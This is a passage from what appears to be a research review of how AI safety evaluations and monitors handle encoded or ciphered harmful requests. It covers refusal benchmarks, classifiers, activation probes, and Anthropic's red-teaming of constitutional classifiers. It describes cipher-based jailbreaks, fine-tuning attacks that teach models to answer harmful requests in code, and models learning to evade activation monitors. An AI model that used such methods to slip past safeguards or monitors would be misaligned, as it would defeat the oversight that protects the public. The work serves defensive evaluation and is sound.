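Gemini 1.5 Pro produced almost no harmful text in those tests, so counting only harmful replies would have made it look like the safest of the five. Many safety benchmarks have this problem when they include encoded requests. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a widely used example, has 440 unsafe instructions on 44 topics, plus 20 rewritten versions of each, some of them encoded. It counts a reply as fulfilment if it provides substantial content that directly helps with the unsafe instruction, and counts everything else as refusal, even if the reply never states a refusal. This is a reasonable way to estimate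 immediate harm, but a model that misreads a cipher and answers with nonsense gets the same score as one that decodes the request and declines it. The next version of the misreading model may decode the request correctly.

A decoding check can separate refusals of harmful content from refusals of text the model cannot read. The researcher asks the model to restate encoded text and interprets refusal rates only for codes the model can read. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied such a check to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. One of the models, Mistral 7B, refused every request in one encoding, whether harmful or harmless. It could not decode that encoding at all, so its refusals are not evidence of safety.

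Models also often repeat an encoded request back without answering it, and this echo can make a model look safer or more dangerous depending on the scoring rules. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used a judge instructed to count an echo as a refusal. When they gave it 1,500 bare encoded texts in place of replies, it classified all of them as refusals. In a sample of replies that the judge had counted as refusals, one independent annotator labelled 63% as echoes or irrelevant text, and another labelled 49%. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of defences for models that process images as well as text, describes how a judge using unmodified scoring rules can mistake an echo of a harmful request for harmful content, and an echo of a harmless question for a direct answer.

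Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They recommend reporting how often a model gave any final answer, since a missing answer isn't a successful refusal. They also judge the visible reasoning separately, because it can contain harmful help even when the model declines in its final answer. Their tests weren't specifically about ciphers, but a model may well decode a message in its reasoning, so a test of encoded requests that scored only the final answer could miss harmful text in the reasoning.

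A model that passes a decoding check may still refuse anything that looks encoded. To test for this, Zhang, Xu and colleagues paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on matching themes, and gave the models both sets in plain English and in one encoding that all four could read. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
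|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

The four models refused harmful encoded requests at rates within 8 percentage points of each other, and all of them look safe by that measure. They differed more in how often they refused harmless encoded requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues call the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests the harm gap. Llama's harm gap fell from 82 points in plain English to zero in code, so its refusal rate no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. Qwen kept a gap of 61 points in code. Mistral refused far more harmful requests in code than in plain English, probably for some reason other than recognising harm.

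The refusal rate on harmful requests alone doesn't show whether a model recognises the harm or has learned to reject strange-looking messages. A model that rejects messages because they look strange may have no protection against a code that looks ordinary, whereas one that recognises the harm might have some. Some people may still be happy for a chatbot to refuse all encoded text, since few users need it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues take no position on that.

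The researchers also ran a condition in which they told the model that the text was encoded but left it in plain English. Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83% in this condition. For Qwen, the announcement made almost no difference, and the encoding itself caused the loss. Results from such tests therefore depend partly on how the researcher introduces the code, to a degree that varies between models.

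The harm gap also varies between encodings. Llama's gap was zero with the main encoding but 18 points with a second encoding that it could read. Qwen's gap with the second encoding was 77 points, close to its level in plain English. So these results don't show that encoding always destroys a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They also come from small models and only 100 requests per condition. Some of the refusals were probably echoes, although removing the echoes barely changed the gaps for the main encoding.

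Zhang, Xu and colleagues used Tülu 3 to test whether further training helps, because its developers published the model after each of three training stages. Between the first stage and the last, the harm gap rose from 55 to 80 points in plain English and from 20 to 46 points in the main encoding. The two improved by about the same amount, so the encoded score remained about 35 points lower. The gain came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. Refusals of harmful encoded requests fell from 99% to 94%, so a benchmark of harmful requests alone would have shown no progress or a slight decline.

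### How useful the unsafe replies are

A judge may also overstate harm by marking a reply as harmful because it sounds confident and stays on topic, even though its instructions are wrong. CipherChat's measure of validity doesn't rule this out, since a reply can be natural and relevant without being correct. If a model answers 70 of 100 encoded requests but only 20 of the answers would work, 70% is a fair measure of its willingness to answer, while 20% is closer to the harm it could do.

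*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced an automatic grader that scores both willingness and ability, and it gives lower scores than judges that look only for compliance. The study also tested whether attacks reduce ability. Because worse answers to harmful questions could reflect partial refusal, the researchers gave the disguised requests to Dolphin, a model that willingly answers forbidden questions. The attacks that made a safety-trained model more willing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also made a safety-trained model's answers to harmless questions worse.

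Grading dangerous answers is difficult, because few people can tell whether a recipe for a weapon would work and nobody should test it. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) avoided the problem by training models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics and biology. The researchers could then bypass the refusals and check the answers against known solutions. They tried eight attack methods on five sets of questions and found that accuracy dropped by up to 92% in mathematics. All the methods got answers, so a test that counted only refusals would have rated them equally dangerous.

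Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much obfuscation reduces the capability of a more powerful model, Claude Opus 4. They gave it GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and let it reason before answering. It got 74.2% right without obfuscation, 32.3% with one obfuscation method, and 49% with another. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first method left the model only slightly better than chance, while the second left it with about half of its advantage over guessing.

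The spread between 32.3% and 49% matters more than the average because an attacker can choose the more effective method and keep looking for a better one. Cunningham and colleagues found the variation concerning because it suggests that attackers could develop methods that preserve more of the model's ability and still get past the safeguards. Two methods are too few to estimate how small the loss of ability could become, and a score on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to long written instructions.

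Later measurements suggest that jailbreaks reduce performance less as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 attack methods, not only encodings, on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum reasoning. Performance fell more on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning than on those that mainly needed recall, so the loss offers least protection when the dangerous part of an answer is a fact the model has memorised. The researchers recommend that developers not count on a meaningful loss of ability when they argue that a frontier model is safe. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.6, and they may lose even less.

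Refusal training cannot reliably replace this protection, because researchers have also found that frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are less aligned in encoded conversations.

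## Tests of monitors that read encoded text or the model's internal activations

If a model may answer a harmful request well in code, the provider has to rely more on separate monitors. A monitor can check the text of a conversation as written, check it after another program has decoded it, or use the activations of the model handling the conversation. Researchers have tested all three methods on encoded requests, but with different models and codes, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

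### What classifiers do with encoded text

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues investigated why classifiers pass encoded requests. They tested two open classifiers, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion). Each classified the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in plain English and in 19 encodings. Twelve were ciphers or standard encodings that replaced the text's characters, and the other seven changed the order of the text or the form of its characters.

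The published rates imply that the two classifiers blocked about 98 and 99 of the 100 harmful prompts in plain English. Neither blocked more than 2 in any of the twelve ciphers and standard encodings. In the other seven encodings, the number blocked ranged from 0 to 92, and the classifiers sometimes differed widely. With one encoding, Llama Guard blocked 85 harmful prompts and WildGuard blocked none, so a provider can't assume that a result for one classifier will hold for another.

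A low block rate doesn't show whether the classifier decoded the prompt, so the researchers trained a probe on the classifier's activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts in plain English. They then ran the same probe on the activations for the encoded versions. If it could still separate the two groups, some of the harmful meaning had probably survived the encoding. A new probe trained on the encoded prompts would have been less informative, because it could have learned any difference between the two groups, including one unrelated to harm.

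They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Researchers usually check whether such a score is meaningful by comparing it with scores from shuffled labels. By that test, the probe worked on 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard. But Zhang and colleagues also asked the general-purpose models behind the two classifiers to decode the same texts. The model behind Llama Guard could not decode 12 of the encodings at all, and the one behind WildGuard could not decode 14. If the classifiers had the same limits, Llama Guard could read at most 7 encodings and WildGuard at most 5, so at least 10 of the apparent successes for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard were false.

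The probe also relied on other clues. One was length, since the harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and every encoding preserved that difference in some form. The probe was also partly matching individual prompts, because it was trained on plain-English versions of the same prompts it was later tested on in code. The researchers therefore added three cumulative checks. The table shows how many encodings passed at each step.

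| Check | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with shuffled labels | 17 | 12 |
| Shuffling only among prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Beating the probe's scores on encodings the underlying model can't decode | 4 | 4 |
| Scoring only prompts that the probe did not train on | 3 | 4 |

The last check also lowered the scores that survived. The highest fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

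In the first analysis, before these checks, Llama Guard appeared to decode 77% of the harmful prompts in one cipher and still pass every one. The model behind Llama Guard can't decode that cipher, so the probe was almost certainly picking up something else. Zhang and colleagues warn that a high rate of apparent decoding with no blocking is typical of a false result in this kind of experiment, and would also be the most publishable finding.

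Another check measured how often the classifiers block harmless text that merely comes with a notice about encoding. Three encodings remained for each classifier after this check. One leaves whole words intact and served as a control, and for another the range of estimates included zero. With the third, Llama Guard decoded and still passed about 8 of every 100 harmful prompts, and WildGuard about 7. These figures were 17 and 23 when the probe could train on the prompts it scored.

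Both classifiers sometimes pass harmful content that is present in their activations, and more training on verdicts might help in those cases. The classifiers did worst on genuine ciphers, but the results don't show whether the harmful content was present in their activations in those cases. The researchers call these cases unmeasured, because a different kind of probe might find meaning that this one missed. The classifiers probably couldn't decode most of these ciphers, but that is an inference from how badly the underlying models did.

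The classifiers also don't seem to block text just because it looks strange. If they did, they would have blocked far more of the ciphers. Adding the notice about encoding to plain English made little difference to how well they separated harmful from harmless prompts. By contrast, Llama 3.1 8B, the chat model in the previous section, began refusing most harmless requests after a similar announcement.

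The study tested two classifiers on one set of English prompts, and the surviving probe scores were only 0.05 to 0.14 above the level that the second check required. It shows that the activations contained the harmful content, but doesn't prove that the classifier could have used it. Testing that would require removing the content from the activations and checking whether the verdict changes, which the researchers name as their next experiment.

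### Decoding before classification

If a classifier can't decode a message, another program can decode it first. *Reflex-Guard*, a fast filter built by Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), searches each prompt for text that looks like Base64, decodes it and labels the result as decoded. A small language model with 33 million parameters then converts the prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a classifier uses those numbers to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful. By default, the filter blocks any prompt whose estimated probability of harm is 0.25 or more.

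In a test on 100 harmful prompts encoded in Base64, the filter caught all of them with its decoding step and only 7 without it. Without decoding, the average estimated probability of harm fell from 0.63 to 0.09. The whole preparation step, including decoding, added less than a tenth of a millisecond per request.

All 100 encoded prompts were harmful, so the test didn't measure how the filter treats harmless encoded text, such as a programmer's Base64. The label that marks decoded text might raise the score. The figures on false alarms are also hard to reconcile. Ahmed and colleagues report a precision of 95.2% at the default threshold, which means about 1 in 20 flagged prompts was harmless, but they also report that none of 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027. They acknowledge that they tested only three types of attack and didn't test attackers who knew how the filter worked.

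The approach depends on recognising the encoding. This can be tricky even for Base64, because an ordinary word may also be valid Base64. "Cake", for example, decodes to three meaningless bytes. A program that decoded everything it could would garble normal prompts, so it needs to check that the result is readable. A pattern written for Base64 also won't detect a cipher that its developer didn't anticipate.

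Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested decoding on a larger scale in *DecipherGuard*. They put a decoding layer in front of Llama Guard that handles Base64, one simple cipher and one less widely supported language. For the cipher, the layer tries every possible key and keeps a version that a language detector identifies as English. The researchers disguised 1,879 harmful prompts with ten techniques each, producing 18,790 test prompts. Llama Guard alone caught 57.65% of them, and the decoding layer added 18.58 percentage points.

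The layer could reverse only three of the ten techniques. If it made no difference to the other seven, it must have improved detection by about 62 points on those three (18.58 ÷ 0.3). That would be a large gain, but only on techniques the researchers had prepared for.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama Guard to detect jailbreaks. This alone raised the share it caught to 91.67%, and adding the decoding layer raised it only to 92.09%. This small gain does not show that training makes decoding unnecessary. The study's 2,000 harmless prompts came from an ordinary collection of instructions, not an encoded one, so a classifier that had learned to block every encoded message would have scored just as well. Adding a decoder at least lets the classifier judge what the message says.

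A provider can also detect that text is encoded without decoding it. Software splits text into tokens for the model, and a common word usually needs only one or two, while scrambled text needs many more. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes flagging prompts that have unusually few characters per token, which takes no extra processing because the system has to split the text anyway. For one simple cipher, this method separated encoded from ordinary text almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and the true positive rate) between 0.994 and 0.998.

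Like other checks for strange-looking text, this method would also flag harmless puzzles and data files, so it makes more sense as a way to select messages for a decoder or a stronger monitor. Neither this method nor a decoder would detect code words agreed on in advance.

### How a linear activation probe works

A probe on the model's own activations doesn't need a list of known encodings, because it can use whatever the model has decoded. The simplest kind is a linear probe. Let *h* be the list of activations at one layer of the model for one token, often the last token of the message. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

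*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Developers find the weights *w* and the constant *b* by training on labeled examples. Suppose a layer had only two activations, *h* = (2, −1), and training had produced *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the estimated probability that the message is harmful is σ(1.5), or about 0.82.

Real layers have thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same, and it takes little extra computation because the model has already produced *h*. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) used a probe with only 262,000 parameters on Llama 3.1 8B. Adapting the same model into a text classifier added about 90 million parameters.

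Such a small probe can compete with a full classifier on some plain-text conversations. He and colleagues compared the two using a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. On conversations about biology, the probe scored 82.2% and the classifier 82.4%. The probe did better on chemical weapons (76.3% against 66.4%) and worse on a more general set of high-stakes conversations (66.5% against 74.0%).

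A probe that monitors a whole conversation produces a score for every token, so developers must also decide how to combine the scores. If they use only the highest score, a few technical terms can make a harmless biology discussion look dangerous. He and colleagues averaged the scores over every stretch of 16 tokens and trained the probe on the mean of the eight highest averages. They also added a training penalty for uneven scores on harmless conversations. At a false positive rate of 1%, these changes raised the true positive rate by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes. The researchers report that long conversations between experts still cause false alarms.

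### The CIFR benchmark

Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) tested linear probes on ciphers in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. They studied fine-tuning services, in which a provider trains a customised copy of its model on examples a customer uploads. A customer can misuse such a service to create a copy that answers harmful requests in cipher, using examples that look harmless to the provider's filters. The researchers built a benchmark, CIFR (Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness), to measure how well a provider could detect harmful requests to these copies without disrupting honest customers.

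The researchers made all the copies from Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta. They chose a large model because smaller ones reasoned poorly in cipher. Some copies had harmless purposes, such as general question answering, protein science or imitating the answers of a stronger model. The harmful copies used seven ciphers in total. The researchers dropped two ciphers that were more secure because the model couldn't write harmful replies in them, so the benchmark covers only codes that this model could use.

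The probe used activations from layer 32 at the last token of the input. The researchers trained one probe for all the copies, using activations from copies with harmless purposes and from copies that used four of the ciphers. They then tested it on new prompts in those four ciphers and in three it wasn't trained on. Two of these three were related to the training ciphers, and the third came from a different family.

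They compared four monitors:

- OpenAI's moderation API, a ready-made classifier for harmful text
- a Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic, with instructions to look for harmful content and encoded messages
- the fine-tuned copy itself, with similar instructions
- the linear probe

The table gives the share of harmful requests in cipher that each monitor caught, averaged over the seven ciphers. The last column gives the range of accuracy on the copies with harmless purposes, which the benchmark tests with both ordinary and openly harmful prompts.

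| Monitor | Lowest, in cipher | Average, in cipher | Highest, in cipher | Accuracy on harmless copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation API | 0% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 65.9% to 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 45.8% | 89.5% | 100% | 83.0% to 99.7% |
| Fine-tuned copy | 87.4% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 86.0% to 99.9% |
| Linear probe | 96.8% | 99.4% | 100% | 99.6% to 100% |

The moderation API caught almost nothing, much like Llama Guard and WildGuard on ciphers. Claude Sonnet caught every harmful request in five of the seven ciphers but fewer than half in one of the other two. The fine-tuned copy was more consistent, but Youstra and colleagues regard it as an untrusted monitor because a customer could choose training examples that undermine its ability to detect harm.

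On two of the three ciphers missing from the probe's training data, both prompted monitors caught slightly more than the probe. The probe's advantage was that it did not perform poorly on any of the seven ciphers. The prompted monitors were also explicitly told to reject encrypted messages. They could do this whenever a message looked encrypted, without decoding it, so their high scores are weak evidence that they recognised the harm.

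Three new ciphers are a fairly narrow test of whether the probe generalizes. Youstra and colleagues describe the one from a different family as another simple substitution cipher, which replaces each character with a fixed symbol, and the training data already contained substitution ciphers. The probe may do worse on codes that work differently.

The researchers describe the probe's false positive rates as low to moderate. Those rates might be acceptable for a fine-tuning service, where a provider could review a suspicious customer's account, but they could be too high for a monitor that checks all the traffic of a popular chatbot, where Cunningham and colleagues aimed for a rate of 0.1%.

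### Why plain-text training was not enough

When trained only on plain text, the probe had limited success on ciphers. Adding one family of ciphers to the training data greatly improved its performance on ciphers it hadn't seen, and each further family helped a little more. Youstra and colleagues infer that the probe had learned to detect harm in a form that doesn't depend on the cipher.

A model that works in cipher has to process the code as well as the meaning, so its activations probably differ from those for the same request in English. A probe whose weights work for English may therefore be slightly off, and training it on examples in cipher would help to correct them. Zhang and colleagues measured a loss of this kind in Llama Guard. Their best probe scored 0.935 when they trained and tested it on plain text, but 0.845 on an encoded version.

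A less encouraging explanation is that the probe recognised the cipher and ignored the content. Every request in cipher in CIFR was harmful, because the researchers did not define harmless use of the harmful copies, so such a probe would have got the same scores. It would also have improved when the training data began to include ciphers. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by never training their probe on encoded prompts. CIFR would need harmless requests in cipher to settle the question. The answer may matter little to a fine-tuning provider, since few honest customers would teach a model a secret cipher, but it would matter for a public chatbot whose users play with codes.

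An experiment by He and colleagues gives better evidence that probes can detect meaning. They tested probes made for the original Llama 3.1 8B on five ciphers, before and after the model was fine-tuned to use each one. Before fine-tuning, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.60, close to guessing. Afterwards, the researchers' new probe reached up to 0.9885 without retraining, compared with 0.999 on plain text. The encoded text looked just as strange both times, so strangeness alone can't explain the improvement.

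It isn't clear why these probes transferred so well when plain-text training failed in CIFR. He and colleagues combined activations from every layer, while the CIFR probe used one layer, and they used the whole exchange instead of only the last token. Their training data also came from attacks that disguise a model's replies, which may have helped the probes detect other disguises.

The near-chance score before fine-tuning is a limited concern, because the probe fails mainly when the model can't decode the cipher, and such a model probably can't give a useful answer in it either. A separate classifier is a greater concern, since it may fail to decode a message that the model handles easily. A probe that checks only the end of the request could also miss harm if the model decodes the message later, while writing its answer. Probes that keep scoring as the reply grows, like those in *Constitutional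 Classifiers++*, would still have a chance to detect it.

### Many independent directions

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space, and the probe's score depends only on how far an activation lies along it. Youstra and colleagues tested how many independent directions could separate harmful from harmless prompts. They fitted a probe, removed the information along its direction, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this for 500 directions. The first 100 or so separated the prompts almost perfectly, and later ones stayed better than chance until around the 300th.

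Earlier research had traced refusal to a single direction, so this result suggests that models represent harm more broadly than they represent refusal. A probe that follows one direction may miss harmful content that shows up only along others. But if someone suppressed the signal along one direction, a provider with several independent probes might still detect the harmful content along others.

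The harmful prompts in cipher also differed from the harmless ones in format and in which copy of the model processed them. Either difference could add directions that have little to do with harm, so the figure of 100 is not a count of kinds of harm. Zhang and colleagues found that a difference of about 12 characters in average length was enough to mislead a probe.

Youstra and colleagues shifted the model's activations along the directions to check whether the directions affected behaviour. Large shifts could make the model comply with a harmful request that it normally refused, while hardly changing its answer to a harmless question. In their published examples, however, a large shift either way along the first direction had this effect. If the direction represented harm in a simple way, opposite shifts should have had opposite effects, so the shifts may just have disrupted refusal.

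### Attackers who know about the probe

Youstra et al. did not test adaptive attackers, who know or suspect that a probe is in use and change their approach to defeat it. He et al. list the same gap among their limitations. This gap matters especially for a fine-tuning service, because the customer influences the activations that the probe reads. A customer who could impair the fine-tuned copy's judgement of its own inputs might also be able to change how harmful requests appear in its activations. He et al. cite research in which language models learned to evade activation monitors that they had not encountered in training.

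An attacker would face some difficulties, because the provider can keep the probe's weights and scores secret, and changing a model enough to hide harmful content might make its answers worse. The many independent directions could also make it harder to hide from several probes at once. But an attacker learns from each blocked request that an approach didn't work, and a patient attacker can try many.

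The detection rates in CIFR therefore apply to ciphers that nobody designed to defeat the probe. They are a good reason to develop probes further, but they don't show how much the rate would fall against people trying to evade the probe. Measuring that requires red-teaming, in which testers repeatedly attack the system and adapt to what it blocks.

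## Red-teaming and production results for classifiers that see both sides of an exchange

Anthropic has published red-teaming results for several versions of its classifiers. It asked testers to find universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that defeat a system's safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The classifiers are meant to stop any kind of attack, not only ciphers, but Anthropic redesigned them partly because attackers could disguise the model's replies.

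### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The name refers to a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to permit and block. For example, the rules for chemical weapons permit high-school chemistry but block help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote sample requests and replies for the categories in the rules. The researchers then translated, paraphrased and otherwise varied these samples and trained the classifiers on the results. A developer can cover a new threat by editing the rules and generating new training data.

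One classifier judged the user's input and another judged the model's output, but neither judged the request and reply together. The output classifier produced a new score after every token, so the system could stop a reply partway through. The researchers anticipated the use of codes and trained the input classifier to block attempts to set them up, along with any other disguise that would make the reply unintelligible on its own. If the input classifier missed such an attempt, the output classifier did not have the key to decode the reply.

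The red-teaming focused on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need detailed, correct help with nearly every step of making a weapon. In the first test, the most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If a project had ten steps, and each had an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, an attacker would get all ten only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). A strategy that works every time is therefore much more dangerous than one that works often, although this calculation overstates the protection because real attackers can retry a failed question or switch strategies.

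For that test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that answered all ten questions. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it impractical as a product.

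The well-known production figures come from a later, less strict version that targets chemical weapons content. It blocked over 95% of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone, and used 23.7% more compute. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase Anthropic says was not statistically significant. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the strict prototype, so they are not evidence of how well the later version resists attack.

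In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a system guarded by classifiers. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their four strategies to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic listed using ciphers and encodings to get past the output classifier among the most successful strategies. The demo was easier to attack than a real product in some ways, because it graded answers immediately and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. A real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out if they worked.

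Further testing by Cunningham and colleagues confirmed that judging the two sides separately left a gap. In January 2026, they described a successor system designed to close it.

### From two classifiers to one

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the user's request before the model answers. As the model writes, the classifier scores the reply in batches of tokens, each time in the context of the conversation so far. If a score is too high, the system stops the reply. The classifier stores its intermediate results, so it doesn't have to reprocess earlier text with every batch.

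Some disguised requests pass the first check and become recognisable only once the model begins to answer. The researchers found that their existing input classifier also worked well when it received both sides of the exchange, without any special training.

The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the two separate classifiers. It used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to check replies, while the older system used a smaller model.

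### The two-stage cascade

Since nearly all conversations are harmless, running a compute-heavy classifier on every one is wasteful. The researchers built a cascade in which an exchange classifier that uses less compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a better classifier for a decision. Because the first stage doesn't refuse anything itself, the researchers could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data.

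Suppose the better classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. The smaller one uses about a third of a unit, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the better one, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. The smaller classifier accounts for about 77% of this because it runs on every exchange.

The full cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from newer underlying models and more efficient software, since the updated second-stage classifier on its own used three times less compute than the single exchange classifier.

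### The streaming probe

Cunningham and colleagues further reduced the computation needed for the first stage by replacing it with a linear probe on the activations of the model that writes the reply. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many. Unlike the probe in CIFR, theirs combines activations from every layer and is a streaming probe, which means it produces a score at every token.

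Let *h*ₜ be the activations at token *t*, and let *z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b* be the probe's score there, before conversion to a probability. A single odd token can have a high score by chance, so during training the researchers average each score with those of the tokens just before it:

*z̄*ₜ = (1/*M*) Σ *z*ₜ₋ₖ, summed over *k* = 0, 1, …, *M* − 1

This is a sliding-window average, taken over a window of *M* tokens that moves forward as the reply grows. The estimated probability of harm is σ(*z̄*ₜ). The researchers used *M* = 16, but a window of four shows the effect. If the last four scores were −3, −3, 5 and −3, the highest score alone would give a probability of harm above 99%. Their average is −1, which gives about 27%. A steady run of 2, 3, 2 and 3 averages 2.5, which gives about 92%.

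Once the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window. Each new average is a fixed mix of the previous average and the latest score, so the system stores one number instead of sixteen.

There is a further difficulty in training. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If two exchanges share the same opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout that opening. The researchers avoid this by weighting the training error at each token by

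*a*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

where the sum covers every position *s* in the exchange that has an average, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. With τ = 1, the value they used, a token with an average score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with −4. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score at little cost, even if harm follows. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, and training strongly discourages it.

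On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe let fewer attacks through than the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost matched the larger second-stage one, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Averaging its scores with those of the larger classifier worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining the two classifiers, probably because the probe and the larger classifier made different mistakes. The test used a fixed set of old attacks, so it couldn't show how well the probe would resist people trying to get past it.

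In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision depends on the sum of the two scores, with the probe's weighted 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45. By the earlier arithmetic, this uses about 0.055 units per exchange instead of 0.43, which matches the reported eightfold saving.

### What the red-teaming found

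Each tester had to find one strategy that got detailed answers to eight CBRN questions. An automatic grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and the answer passed if it earned at least half as many points. The researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. They divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries, because some systems had received far more testing than others.

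| System | Model it guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 |

Cunningham and colleagues say that the separate classifiers had 2.2 times as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the exchange classifier. The published counts give a slightly lower ratio of about 2.1. A bigger problem is that the comparison depends on only 15 vulnerabilities.

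If the two systems were equally easy to break, we would expect about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities to be in the exchange classifier, which received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries (24.5%). The chance of finding two or fewer there would be about 25% (a one-sided *p* of 0.25). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the old system's vulnerabilities per query to the exchange classifier's runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the exchange classifier could be anywhere from twice as easy to break to about 19 times harder.

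The evidence looks somewhat better for the three newer systems combined. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, a rate about 2.3 times lower than for the separate classifiers, and the same test gives a *p* of about 0.045. But this comparison was made after the results were known, and it combines systems with different classifiers and test rules. Both calculations also treat the vulnerabilities as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if one tester found a weakness and reported several variants of it.

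The separate classifiers and the exchange classifier also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because the classifiers provide most of the protection. An earlier result supports this view. On a sample of prompts from the 2025 red-teaming, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without refusal training, 14% with it, and 0.5% with both classifiers added. But that model was older, and refusal training may do more in Opus 4.

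Some of the improvement may come from the exchange classifier's size rather than from judging the reply together with the request. The exchange classifier used a larger model to check replies than the old system did, and Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers catch more attacks. Anthropic could separate the two effects by testing an exchange classifier against an output classifier of the same size on the same model.

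The paper doesn't break the vulnerabilities down by type of attack either, so the counts don't show how many coded replies the exchange classifier caught or missed. There is still a good argument that an exchange classifier should handle coded replies better.

The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort. Testers of the final system made 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so many were probably automated or small variations on the one before. Many small variations may test a system less thoroughly than a few new ideas. The researchers also counted queries only from users whose messages the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. Which users exceeded that threshold depended on how often each classifier refused, so it may not have excluded the same kind of user in each test.

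The times testers reported were mixed. On the old system, they found four strategies that got the model to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. On the exchange classifier, they found one, which took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the final system took 30.

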